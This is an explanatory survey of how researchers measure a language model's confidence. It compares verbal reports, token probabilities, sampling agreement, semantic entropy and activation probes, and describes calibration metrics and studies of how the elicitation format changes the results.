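# What Confidence Formats Elicit and What Language Models Represent About Their Uncertainty

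## What is meant by a model's confidence?

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. They answer nearly every question, and their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones, so anyone who relies on them has reason to ask how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers call this the model's confidence, but they use the word for several quantities, which they obtain in different ways and which often differ. Some come from what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is, and others come from probabilities and internal activity that never appear in the text. Much of the research since 2022 examines how these two kinds are related, and in particular whether a written statement such as "90% sure" reflects anything inside the model.

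### Five readings of one answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Suppose a model correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson". There are at least five ways to put a number on its confidence.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states on request, as a number, a label or a phrase such as "almost certain". The elicitation format is everything about the request that shapes the model's report: the wording, the scale, the position, and whether an answer or some reasoning comes first. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a one-stage format, in which the model gives its answer and confidence together, from a two-stage format, in which the model is asked for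 its confidence in a second round. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tests a format in which the model rates its confidence in each step of its reasoning and the experimenter multiplies the ratings, so that five steps at 95% give an overall confidence of 77%. Because the score changes with the format, it is imprecise to speak of "the" verbal confidence of a model.

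Token confidence uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. Long answers multiply more numbers below one and come out as less probable, which is why researchers usually take the average log-probability over the N tokens of the answer:

(1/N) × Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

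Here x is the question and sᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. If "Thomas" has a probability of 0.5, and "Jefferson" has a probability of 0.98 after "Thomas", the product is 0.49. The length-normalised value, converted back into a probability, is 0.70. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this averaging assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes true. A more serious problem is that the probabilities apply to strings rather than to their meanings. A model that splits its probability between "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" has low token confidence, even though both strings give the same answer. Token confidence can also be high for a false claim. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word fits its neighbours.

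A model can also grade its own answer. The prompt repeats the question, adds "Thomas Jefferson" as a proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The experimenter then measures the probability the model assigns to (A), which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses a similar measure, the "indirect logit". Both are still token probabilities, but the token now stands for a verdict on the claim, so the phrasing of the answer matters much less. P(True) is an estimate about the world, namely whether the proposed answer is correct. It is only indirectly about the model, which typically has no explicit indication of whether the answer is its own or somebody else's.

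For sampling agreement, the experimenter puts the question several times with some randomness switched on and counts how often the answer recurs. With M samples Ŷᵢ and an original answer Ỹ, Xiong and colleagues compute

C = (1/M) × Σ 1[Ŷᵢ = Ỹ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate one of their prompts with five candidate answers to the presidents question: Jefferson twice, and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. Agreement on Jefferson would then be 0.4.

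Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, refines this by measuring disagreement in meaning. The procedure samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the distribution over groups c:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × log P(c | x)

P(c | x) is the summed probability of all answers in the group. Two answers belong to the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two groups, because both Paris answers belong to one group. When token probabilities are unavailable, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues,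 2024) uses the share of samples in each group instead. This gives an entropy of 1.33 for the five presidents, not far below the maximum of 1.61 for five different answers.

Both sampling measures can mislead. A model that has learned a common misconception repeats it every time and scores as certain, so Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, the kind that change with the random seed. The grouping can also go wrong. In one of their cases it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and signalled uncertainty where there was hardly any. Some questions also have many right answers. Lin and colleagues use "Name any prime number below 208", on which a model could give many different answers and be right each time.

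The fifth reading uses the model's internal state instead of its output. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every token position carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on such vectors to predict some quantity, for example whether the answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the final internal state. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier gone further, adding an output that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before there is any answer to judge. They sampled 30 answers per question to measure how often the model was right, then retrained the whole model along with the new output. This training can change the model as well as read it, so P(IK) is more than a probe in the narrow sense.

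### Calibration and discrimination

These readings can all differ for the same answer even when each is calculated correctly. Researchers compare them by checking them against the truth in two separate respects.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all answers with a confidence of 80%, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). In the standard form, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, one sorts the n answers into bins Bₘ by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of answers:

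ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

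A model can do well on ECE and poorly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, a model gives ten answers, of which five are right. If it rates all ten at 50%, its average confidence equals its accuracy and ECE is 0, but the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5. If it instead rates the right answers at 99% and the wrong ones at 90%, every right answer ranks above every wrong one and AUROC is 1. But average confidence is then 94.5% while accuracy is still 50%, so ECE is 0.445 when computed with ten equal bins, the top one running from 0.9 to 1.0.

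| Measure | All rated 50% | Right 99%, wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins, 0.90 in the top bin | 0 | 0.445 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins, 0.90 in the bin below | 0 | 0.455 |
| ECE, ten bins with one answer each | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| Brier score (mean squared error) | 0.25 | 0.405 |

The middle rows show the effect of changing the bins. Guo and colleagues draw them so that a confidence of exactly 0.90 falls in the bin below the top one, which changes the result slightly. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into each bin. With only ten answers, that means one per bin, and the uninformative ratings look worse than the overconfident ones. Large samples reduce this effect, but it still matters. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), the original definition of ECE left the binning ambiguous, and Tian and colleagues describe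 a version with squared gaps. ECE values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

One of the two defects is also easier to repair. With a set of labelled answers, anyone can learn to read this model's "99%" as right and its "90%" as wrong. Tian and colleagues did something similar with phrases. They first used a survey of 123 people to convert expressions such as "likely" into probabilities, then replaced those values with the accuracy they observed for each phrase on held-out questions. For GPT-3.5 on science exam questions, ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.064. No such conversion can separate right answers from wrong ones in the other case, because all ten answers are rated 50%.

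Real systems lie between these extremes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for the verbal confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Farquhar and colleagues compared four of the other signals across 30 combinations of tasks and models, though the models are now fairly old. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, while entropy over token sequences, P(True) and the probe averaged between 0.687 and 0.698. The probe did even worse on questions unlike those it was trained on.

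### How the measures came about

For a long time, research on calibration focused on the probabilities a network computes. Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to get a model to state calibrated confidence about its own answers in words. In May 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction problems, using its actual success rate on each type of problem as the target confidence. On a new set of questions with several correct answers, the mean squared error of the stated confidence was 22.0 (in percentage terms), compared with 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the errors were 15.5 and 15.3, so the stated confidence was no better than the constant guess by this measure.

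Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that large models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the options were labelled with letters. The same paper introduced P(True) and P(IK). However, the models the public uses are trained further on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF), which tends to distort their probabilities. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that several such models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their "conditional probabilities", which were estimated from ten samples per question and are called sampling agreement here. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, ECE was 0.140 for sampling agreement and 0.068 for stated confidence. Discrimination, assessed with a measure similar in purpose to AUROC, was nearly the same for both, at 0.869 and 0.879 respectively.

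A month later, Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Across five models and a range of reasoning tasks, stated confidence was far too high, mostly falling between 80% and 100% in multiples of five. Methods with access to token probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 for methods without it in the comparison they cite. They call this gap narrow, though 0.522 is hardly better than chance. Their results conflict less with the earlier paper than it seems, because that paper mainly shows a gain in calibration, theirs mainly shows weak discrimination, and the tasks differ.

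### Looking inside and intervening

The scores described so far don't explain how a model arrives at the number it writes. To explain this, researchers look for an internal uncertainty variable, a quantity in the activations that varies with how uncertain the model is, whether or not the model reports it. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain this information, not that the model uses it to produce the number. Kumaran and colleagues could decode correctness and verbal confidence even at token positions where interfering with the activations had no effect on the reported confidence.

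Researchers therefore combine probes with interventions. In activation steering, they find a direction along which activations differ between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. They add a multiple of it to the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, then observe whether the stated confidence rises or falls. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, first overwrote the model's representation of the answer with an average from other trials, which eliminated its high confidence ratings. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Where the rating recovers, the restored activations carry enough information to drive it, at least in part.

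Each position in these models can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. In all such experiments, the activations just after the answer therefore cannot depend on a request for confidence that comes later.

### Four things a report could be

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 publications on stated uncertainty, distinguishes two roles that such statements can play. A model may communicate an estimate from another method, or it may produce and communicate the estimate in one step.

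The confidence report may be a readout of an internal state that existed before the request. Kumaran and colleagues call this cached retrieval, and their experiments support it for the models they examined. If it is correct, activations at the post-answer position (the first token after the answer) should predict the report, and steering those activations should change it. Reports elicited with different wordings should also rank a set of answers in much the same order, even where the scales differ.

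The model may instead compute its confidence only when asked, which Kumaran and colleagues call the just-in-time hypothesis. Steering at the post-answer position should then have little effect, because no dedicated confidence state exists there yet. Blocking access to the question and answer at the moment of the report should disrupt the number, because the model needs them to compute it. The wording of the request also becomes part of the input, so a new wording could change how the answers rank by confidence. Steering at the last position before the report cannot distinguish retrieval from new computation, because it should work in both cases.

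A third possibility is that requesting a confidence report changes the state being reported. A request made before the answer can change the answer itself. A request made after the answer cannot change activations at earlier positions, for the reason given above, but it can change everything that follows, including a second attempt at the answer or the model's decision to commit to the answer or abstain. If the request does have such an effect, matched runs with and without it should differ in their answers, abstentions or later activations. The report might then be accurate for the run that includes the request but misleading about the run without it.

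Finally, the number may follow an output habit that ignores the answer. In that case, the model would still write 90% if "James Monroe" replaced "Thomas Jefferson" in the prompt. The clustering that Xiong and colleagues observed is consistent with such a habit but does not establish it, since people also round to multiples of five, as Ulmer and colleagues note, and a rounded number can still report confidence in the answer. Good calibration does not rule out a habit either. A model that always writes 80% on a test where it gets 80% right has an ECE of 0, and Lin and colleagues concede that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

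Even good discrimination is not conclusive. The training labels in Lin and colleagues reflected the type of problem, so "10 × 10 = 100" could be assigned low confidence merely because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. A model that learns this kind of rule will rank right answers above wrong ones on a mixed test without evaluating the individual answers. Detecting this requires holding the question fixed and varying the answer. The possibilities can also occur together. For example, a model might retrieve a stored estimate of 87% and then write 90% by default.

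## How much does measured confidence change with the way it is measured?

If a model bases its reported confidence on a state it already has, it should rank its answers in much the same order whether it writes a number, picks a label or decides whether to answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tests this on five small versions (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model family. Each model received 500 questions from each of six sets, three on factual recall and three on mathematics, for a total of 15,000 model-question pairs.

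### Three formats with little in common

The experiment elicited confidence in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass earned nothing. Ghosh and colleagues set a criterion in advance that every pair of formats should reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.60. This statistic is 1 when two scores rank the answers in the same order and about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

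The three measures of confidence were at most weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.126 between integers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.069 between integers and the choice to answer. One reason is that the integers hardly varied, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher.

These high numbers also fit badly with what the models did when points were at stake. A model with probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer. But the model passed in 26.8% of the cases where it gave an integer of 90 or more. Passing may often have been the better judgement, because only 28% of the answers were correct on the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had complete data.

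### What calibration leaves out

Low agreement between formats does not show which of them, if any, is informative. For that, one has to compare the reports with the truth, and the Brier score allows a finer comparison than ECE. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and it splits into three parts, a result from weather forecasting:

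Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (confₖ − accₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ × (1 − ȳ)

Here nₖ of the N answers fall into bin k, confₖ and accₖ are their average confidence and accuracy, and ȳ is the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and despite its name, lower values are better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs between bins, so that an answer's confidence helps predict whether it is correct. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so it is the same for any confidence score.

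In the earlier example of ten answers, rating them all at 50% makes reliability and resolution 0, so the Brier score of 0.25 comes entirely from the uncertainty term. With ratings of 99% and 90%, each in its own bin, resolution reaches its maximum of 0.25 and cancels the uncertainty term, so the Brier score equals the reliability term, 0.405.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the split to verbal confidence from the five labels, agreement among ten samples, and a probe of the model's activations. The base rate is 0.2815, so the uncertainty term is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. Readers can check the published parts by adding them up.

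| Signal | ECE, ten bins | Reliability | Resolution | Reliability − resolution + 0.2023 | Published Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence (labels) | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1724 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1529 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1466 | 0.1465 |

The sums match the published scores to within about 0.001. Small differences are normal because the split is exact only if all confidences within a bin are equal. Verbal confidence has the best ECE and sampling agreement the worst. But sampling agreement has twice the resolution, and the Brier score, which accounts for both calibration and resolution, reverses the order.

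We can also learn little about the labels the models chose from the good calibration of verbal confidence in this comparison, because the scores in the table appear to have been recalibrated. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated verbal confidence never exceeds 0.50, which is close to what a forecaster would produce by always predicting the historical average. Fitting the correction separately to each combination can even add a kind of resolution, because the easy sets then receive higher confidence than the hard ones, whatever the model wrote about a particular answer. The correlation between the verbal scores and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after recalibration, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty.

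### Numbers from a short list

Larger models also crowd their confidence ratings at the top of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six of them, including GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, to rate their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. The questions covered general knowledge, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of these. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

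Would a different scale yield better reports? Dai and Wang varied the scale and measured the result with meta-d′, a statistic from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people judge their own performance. One chooses a cut-off and counts every confidence above it as high. H is the share of right answers with high confidence and F the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Then

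meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 (with rounding). If the two shares are equal, it is 0. Unlike average confidence, it does not reward or punish a general tendency towards high numbers, at least if the normal curve describes the data well.

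A scale from 0 to 20 gave a higher meta-d′ than one from 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh, older one. GPT-5.2 rose from 1.84 to 1.92, and Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the six, from 1.22 to 1.34. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest values throughout. Dai and Wang also report an efficiency ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′. In a psychological experiment, d′ measures how well a person tells two stimuli apart, so the ratio measures how much of that ability is reflected in their confidence ratings. Question answering has no pair of stimuli, and the paper defines d′ with the same formula as meta-d′ but a different cut-off. This makes the ratio hard to interpret here, so meta-d′ is the safer measure.

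Even so, the advantage of the 0–20 scale may be partly an artefact of the cut-offs, which the paper sets at 0.90 and 0.95 after converting all scales to the range from 0 to 1. With the lower cut-off, a 90 on the longest scale counts as low and a 95 as high, while on the shortest scale only a 5 counts as high. Models mostly answer with a handful of values, so the results depend a good deal on which of those values are above the cut-off. Dai and Wang list the need for a cut-off as a limitation.

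Their other manipulations don't depend on this detail. When the permitted range was 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies fell well outside it, and at least 58% were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are. With a range of 60 to 100, replies stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new scale, and meta-d′ for GPT-5.2 dropped to 1.38. A model that converted an internal estimate into the requested units would not respond in these ways. These results fit an output habit, though every model still gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones on average.

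### The effect of tone

Measured confidence depends at least partly on the scale. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares verbal confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 with token confidence, defined here as the probability of the chosen option among the options on offer. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, the average correlation between the two across questions was 0.135.

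The test of tone added a remark before the task in prompts to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The remark criticised the model's earlier answers, praised them, or was irrelevant (one version mentions a conversation with a toaster about philosophy). All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with token confidence.

| Remark before the task | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token confidence |
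|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.178 |

Oddly, criticism made the models more confident. They may have responded less to what the remark said than to the presence of extra text, though praise had the largest effect. The averages moved by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, but the correlation fell by a third to a half, so the reports would have looked stable to someone who checked only the averages.

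Zhang and colleagues also tried the opposite, instructing the model to make its reported confidence reflect its output probabilities. This had no significant effect on either figure. The confidence scores in the prompt's worked examples did make a difference. When both examples had the same score, the reported scores clustered together and their correlation with token confidence fell. Examples with very high scores raised the reported scores to between 8 and 10.

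### Evidence of stability

Other results suggest that confidence is quite robust to rewording. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including verbal confidence, on 11 models. They reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and compared the scores for answers with the same meaning. For most methods, the scores changed little. Dai and Wang found something similar for GPT-5.2 on general knowledge questions. Asking the model to play a calibrated forecaster barely changed the efficiency ratio, reversing the labels at the ends of the scale lowered it slightly, and the advantage of the 0–20 scale was the same each time.

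How far this contradicts the low correlations depends on the statistic. The robustness score of Xia and colleagues is

1 − (average standard deviation of the confidence across rewordings)

so a score of 0.90 means that the confidence in an answer typically varies by ten percentage points. This measures how far apart the values are, and a rank correlation measures whether they come in the same order. Suppose a model picks 90, 95 or 100 at random each time. The standard deviation is about four points, so robustness is about 0.96, yet two rounds of such reports have a correlation of zero. With replies crowded at the top of the scale, high robustness and low rank correlation can describe the same data. The finding for GPT-5.2 concerns an average over many questions too, and it leaves open whether individual answers kept their places.

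Xia and colleagues recognize that stability alone is easy to achieve. They simulated a confidence score based only on the difficulty of each question, regardless of the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and perfect stability when the wording of an answer changed, but it gave the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Most of the real methods they tested also had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings.

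### Size, ceilings and kinds of response

Ghosh and colleagues tested small models. Larger models may give more consistent reports, but they don't do so reliably. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 had the highest meta-d′ under every scale and went outside the 3–38 range least often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro went outside it in 18.3% of cases, more often than three of the four open-weight models, and Llama-3-8B scored higher on the ordinary scale than the larger Qwen3-30B. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between verbal and token confidence rose with size in base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned models. The comparison of integers, labels and passes includes no model above 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether a stronger model would be more consistent across those three formats.

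A ceiling explains more, because when nearly all integers are 90 or above, a few arbitrary choices between 90, 95 and 100 decide the ranking, which shrinks any correlation. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression over 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, where stated numbers that varied more correlated better with token confidence. In larger instruction-tuned models, token confidence was often at the ceiling instead, with probabilities close to 1 for most answers. But more variation in the stated numbers also went along with a greater distance between the two scores, and because the regression is observational, it doesn't show that forcing a model to vary its numbers would make them more informative.

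The ceiling can't account for everything in the Qwen2.5 results either. It affects the integers, but the correlation between labels and passes, which doesn't involve integers, was only 0.247. Part of that shortfall is mathematical, because a choice with two outcomes can't reproduce a fine ranking. Even if a model passed on exactly the answers with the lowest confidence, the Spearman correlation between its choices and a score without ties would be at most 0.87. The criterion of 0.60 is therefore stricter than it looks for the two pairs that include the choice, but 0.247 is still far below it.

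The third explanation is that rewording a request and changing the kind of response are different interventions. A reworded request still requires a number on the same scale, so the model can repeat the numbers it uses most often. A label requires different vocabulary, and an option to pass requires a decision that depends on both the model's confidence and how it weighs points gained against points lost. Two people who are equally sure of an answer may bet differently on it. This would explain why the most striking disagreements are between numbers and passes, and it fits the good results under rewording. The effect of tone fits less well, because the correlation with token confidence fell even though the scale and the request stayed the same. A proper test would vary both wording and response type for the same answers from the same models, to measure how much of the variance each explains.

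### Token confidence depends on the prompt too

Token confidence could serve as the standard for settling such disagreements, since the model computes it anyway and it doesn't depend on reporting habits. This is hard to check because a new prompt usually changes the answers too. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025, updated with experiments from August 2026) asked four commercial models the same factual questions with and without web search and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 1. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, and calibration got worse across the models. The models had given different answers based on different evidence, so the change in calibration cannot be attributed to the way they reported confidence.

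*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) avoids this by fixing the answer. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 settings. The prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer. They fed each version back into the model and recorded the probability of each answer token. The token score is the length-normalised probability described earlier.

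Identical answers had a mean token score of 0.149 in the bare context, where they followed the question and the word "Answer:". The mean was 0.732 when they followed the original prompt and the word "Guess:", the context in which the model had produced them.

The change in context altered how token confidence ranked the answers as well as its scale, so rescaling alone would not correct for it. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 in the bare context to 0.757 in the original one on average, with increases in all 20 settings. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both contexts, so it separated right from wrong answers better than token confidence in the bare context and worse in the original one. A study that used only one of these contexts would have reached a firm conclusion about which signal is better, but that conclusion would have depended on the choice of context. In 8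 of the 20 settings, the better signal changed between contexts and the confidence intervals excluded a tie in both.

ECE does not show any of this. Averaged over the settings, it was 0.309 in the bare context and 0.308 in the original one, because the token score was too low in the bare context (in 18 of 20 settings) and too high in the original one (in all 20), by about the same amount. When Kim and Kang fitted a calibration curve in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score got worse in every setting.

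To find out which part of the prompt is responsible, they built it up in steps. They combined four texts with the two markers that introduce the answer and scored the same answers in all eight combinations.

| Text before the marker | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
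| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the change comes with the instruction to give a short guess and nothing else. Adding the request for a probability has little effect on the ranking when the marker is "Guess:" and lowers AUROC by 0.033 when it is "Answer:". The effect of adding each part of the prompt depends on the order in which the parts are added, so no part accounts for a fixed share of the total. The fact that a prompt doesn't mention confidence is not a good reason to call it neutral, because two of the four texts neither ask for a probability nor impose the rest of the template, and their scores are far apart.

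A plausible reason is that token probabilities apply to strings. After a bare question, a chat model might well begin a full sentence, so the lone word "Paris" gets a low probability even if the model would name no other city. When the prompt demands a short answer, the main alternatives to "Paris" are other cities, so the probability better reflects how confident the model is in the fact. Multiple-choice results support this explanation, since both prompts there ask for a single letter and the choice of context hardly affected ECE for four of the five models. The fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, still showed a large shift.

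Another part of the effect comes from selection. A model that always takes the most probable next token tends to give its answer a high score in the context where it generated that answer. Kim and Kang had each model answer the questions again under a shorter prompt, then scored both sets of answers in both contexts. The original answers scored 0.187 higher than the new ones in the original context, while the two sets differed by 0.008 in the bare context.

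The shift was larger in three Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters than the average for the small models. It was weaker in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they removed the request for confidence from their prompts. Under one of two prompts, the average probability of the chosen option rose from 0.569 to 0.617 in base models, but it did not change significantly in instruction-tuned ones. Accuracy stayed the same in both.

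### What verbal confidence responds to when the answer is fixed

The same design can be applied to verbal confidence. Kim and Kang kept the original prompt but wrote an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model supply only the probability, without telling it where the answer came from. As a check, they first supplied the model's own answer. About 97% of the individual confidence values stayed exactly the same, so the procedure itself has little effect on the reported confidence.

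The next test changed the answer whose confidence was measured. On trivia questions, which come with a list of accepted spellings, the reference answer received 11.4 points more confidence (out of 100) than the first alternative on the list, although both are correct. On the same dataset, the reference answer received only 7.4 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. When the first alternative replaced the reference answer, the wrong answer received 1.9 points more than the correct one. Across all four datasets, the correct answer received more confidence than the plausible wrong one in about a third of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%.

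A familiar spelling may matter here. The reference form matched the model's own correct answers in 77% of cases, and the first alternative matched them in 18%. On questions a model had got wrong, it assigned its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer.

Verbal confidence does depend on the answer, however. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer that belonged to an unrelated question, average confidence was only 18%. This is evidence against the simplest version of an output habit, in which the model writes 90% regardless of the answer. Verbal confidence separates absurd answers from sensible ones much better than it separates right answers from equally plausible wrong ones.

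### What the instability proves

No single number can stand for the model's confidence. A 90% threshold for integers does not predict whether a model will pass, and a threshold for token confidence becomes useless under another prompt. A confidence figure therefore needs to be reported with its elicitation format or scoring context. No formula can convert one scale to another, because the scales rank the answers differently.

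Two confidence reports can correlate weakly even if they reflect a common state, because one poor format is enough to produce a low correlation, however good the other is. If the reports are noisy readings of one quantity and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them is the product of each report's correlation with that quantity. The correlation of 0.126 between integers and labels would result if each correlated with the state at about 0.35, or if the labels correlated with it at 0.90 and the integers at 0.14.

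Taken at face value, the three correlations from Ghosh and colleagues rule out this simple model. With one underlying quantity and unrelated errors, the product of the three could not be negative, but it is, because integers and passes correlate at −0.069. This is weak evidence against the model because the value is close to zero, most of the integers are at the ceiling, and differences between models or question sets could produce it on their own. The errors are also unlikely to be unrelated when the same model has the same habits in every format.

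There is better evidence that the models' behaviour contains information that their stated confidence leaves out. On the same 842 questions, agreement among samples had twice the resolution of the labels, and the probe of activations had 1.6 times as much. These results don't show that a dedicated confidence state exists, since answers can vary more on hard questions without the model representing that fact anywhere. Perfect agreement between formats would not have shown it either, because a model that gave every answer the same high rating would be consistent under any wording.

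## Do models carry a signal of uncertainty before they are asked for one?

A model's stated confidence can be based on an existing internal state only if that state is present before anyone asks about confidence. To look for such a state, researchers give a model questions that never mention confidence and train a probe to predict from the activations how well or how consistently the model will answer. These probes usually do much better than chance, but they may be detecting something other than uncertainty, because the questions that a model answers badly also differ from the others in subject, wording and type.

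### How to build a probe

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, took questions from four datasets and told the model to answer briefly. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing the most probable next token. The experimenter stores the activations at one layer and one token position.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times with randomness switched on, and the experimenter computes the semantic entropy of the ten answers.
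3. A cut-off turns the entropy into a label, "high" or "low". Kossen and colleagues choose the cut-off that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the stored activations.
5. The experimenter tests the regression on new questions, usually by AUROC.

Once trained, the probe does not need the ten extra answers. Kossen and colleagues could predict high entropy from activations at the end of the answer and also at the last token of the question, where they cannot depend on the answer. In the later layers, AUROC reached between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of the answer, depending on the model and dataset, and was only slightly lower at the end of the question.

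Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fit their probe in a simpler way. They average the activations for all questions that the model answers correctly (μ₁) and for all that it answers incorrectly (μ₀). The difference between the averages is a direction, and the score of a new activation vector h is its position along that direction:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀw / ‖w‖

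Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score means that h is closer to the average for correct answers. The probe is deliberately limited to information that lies along a single straight line, so its success is better evidence about the activations than a more powerful classifier's success would be.

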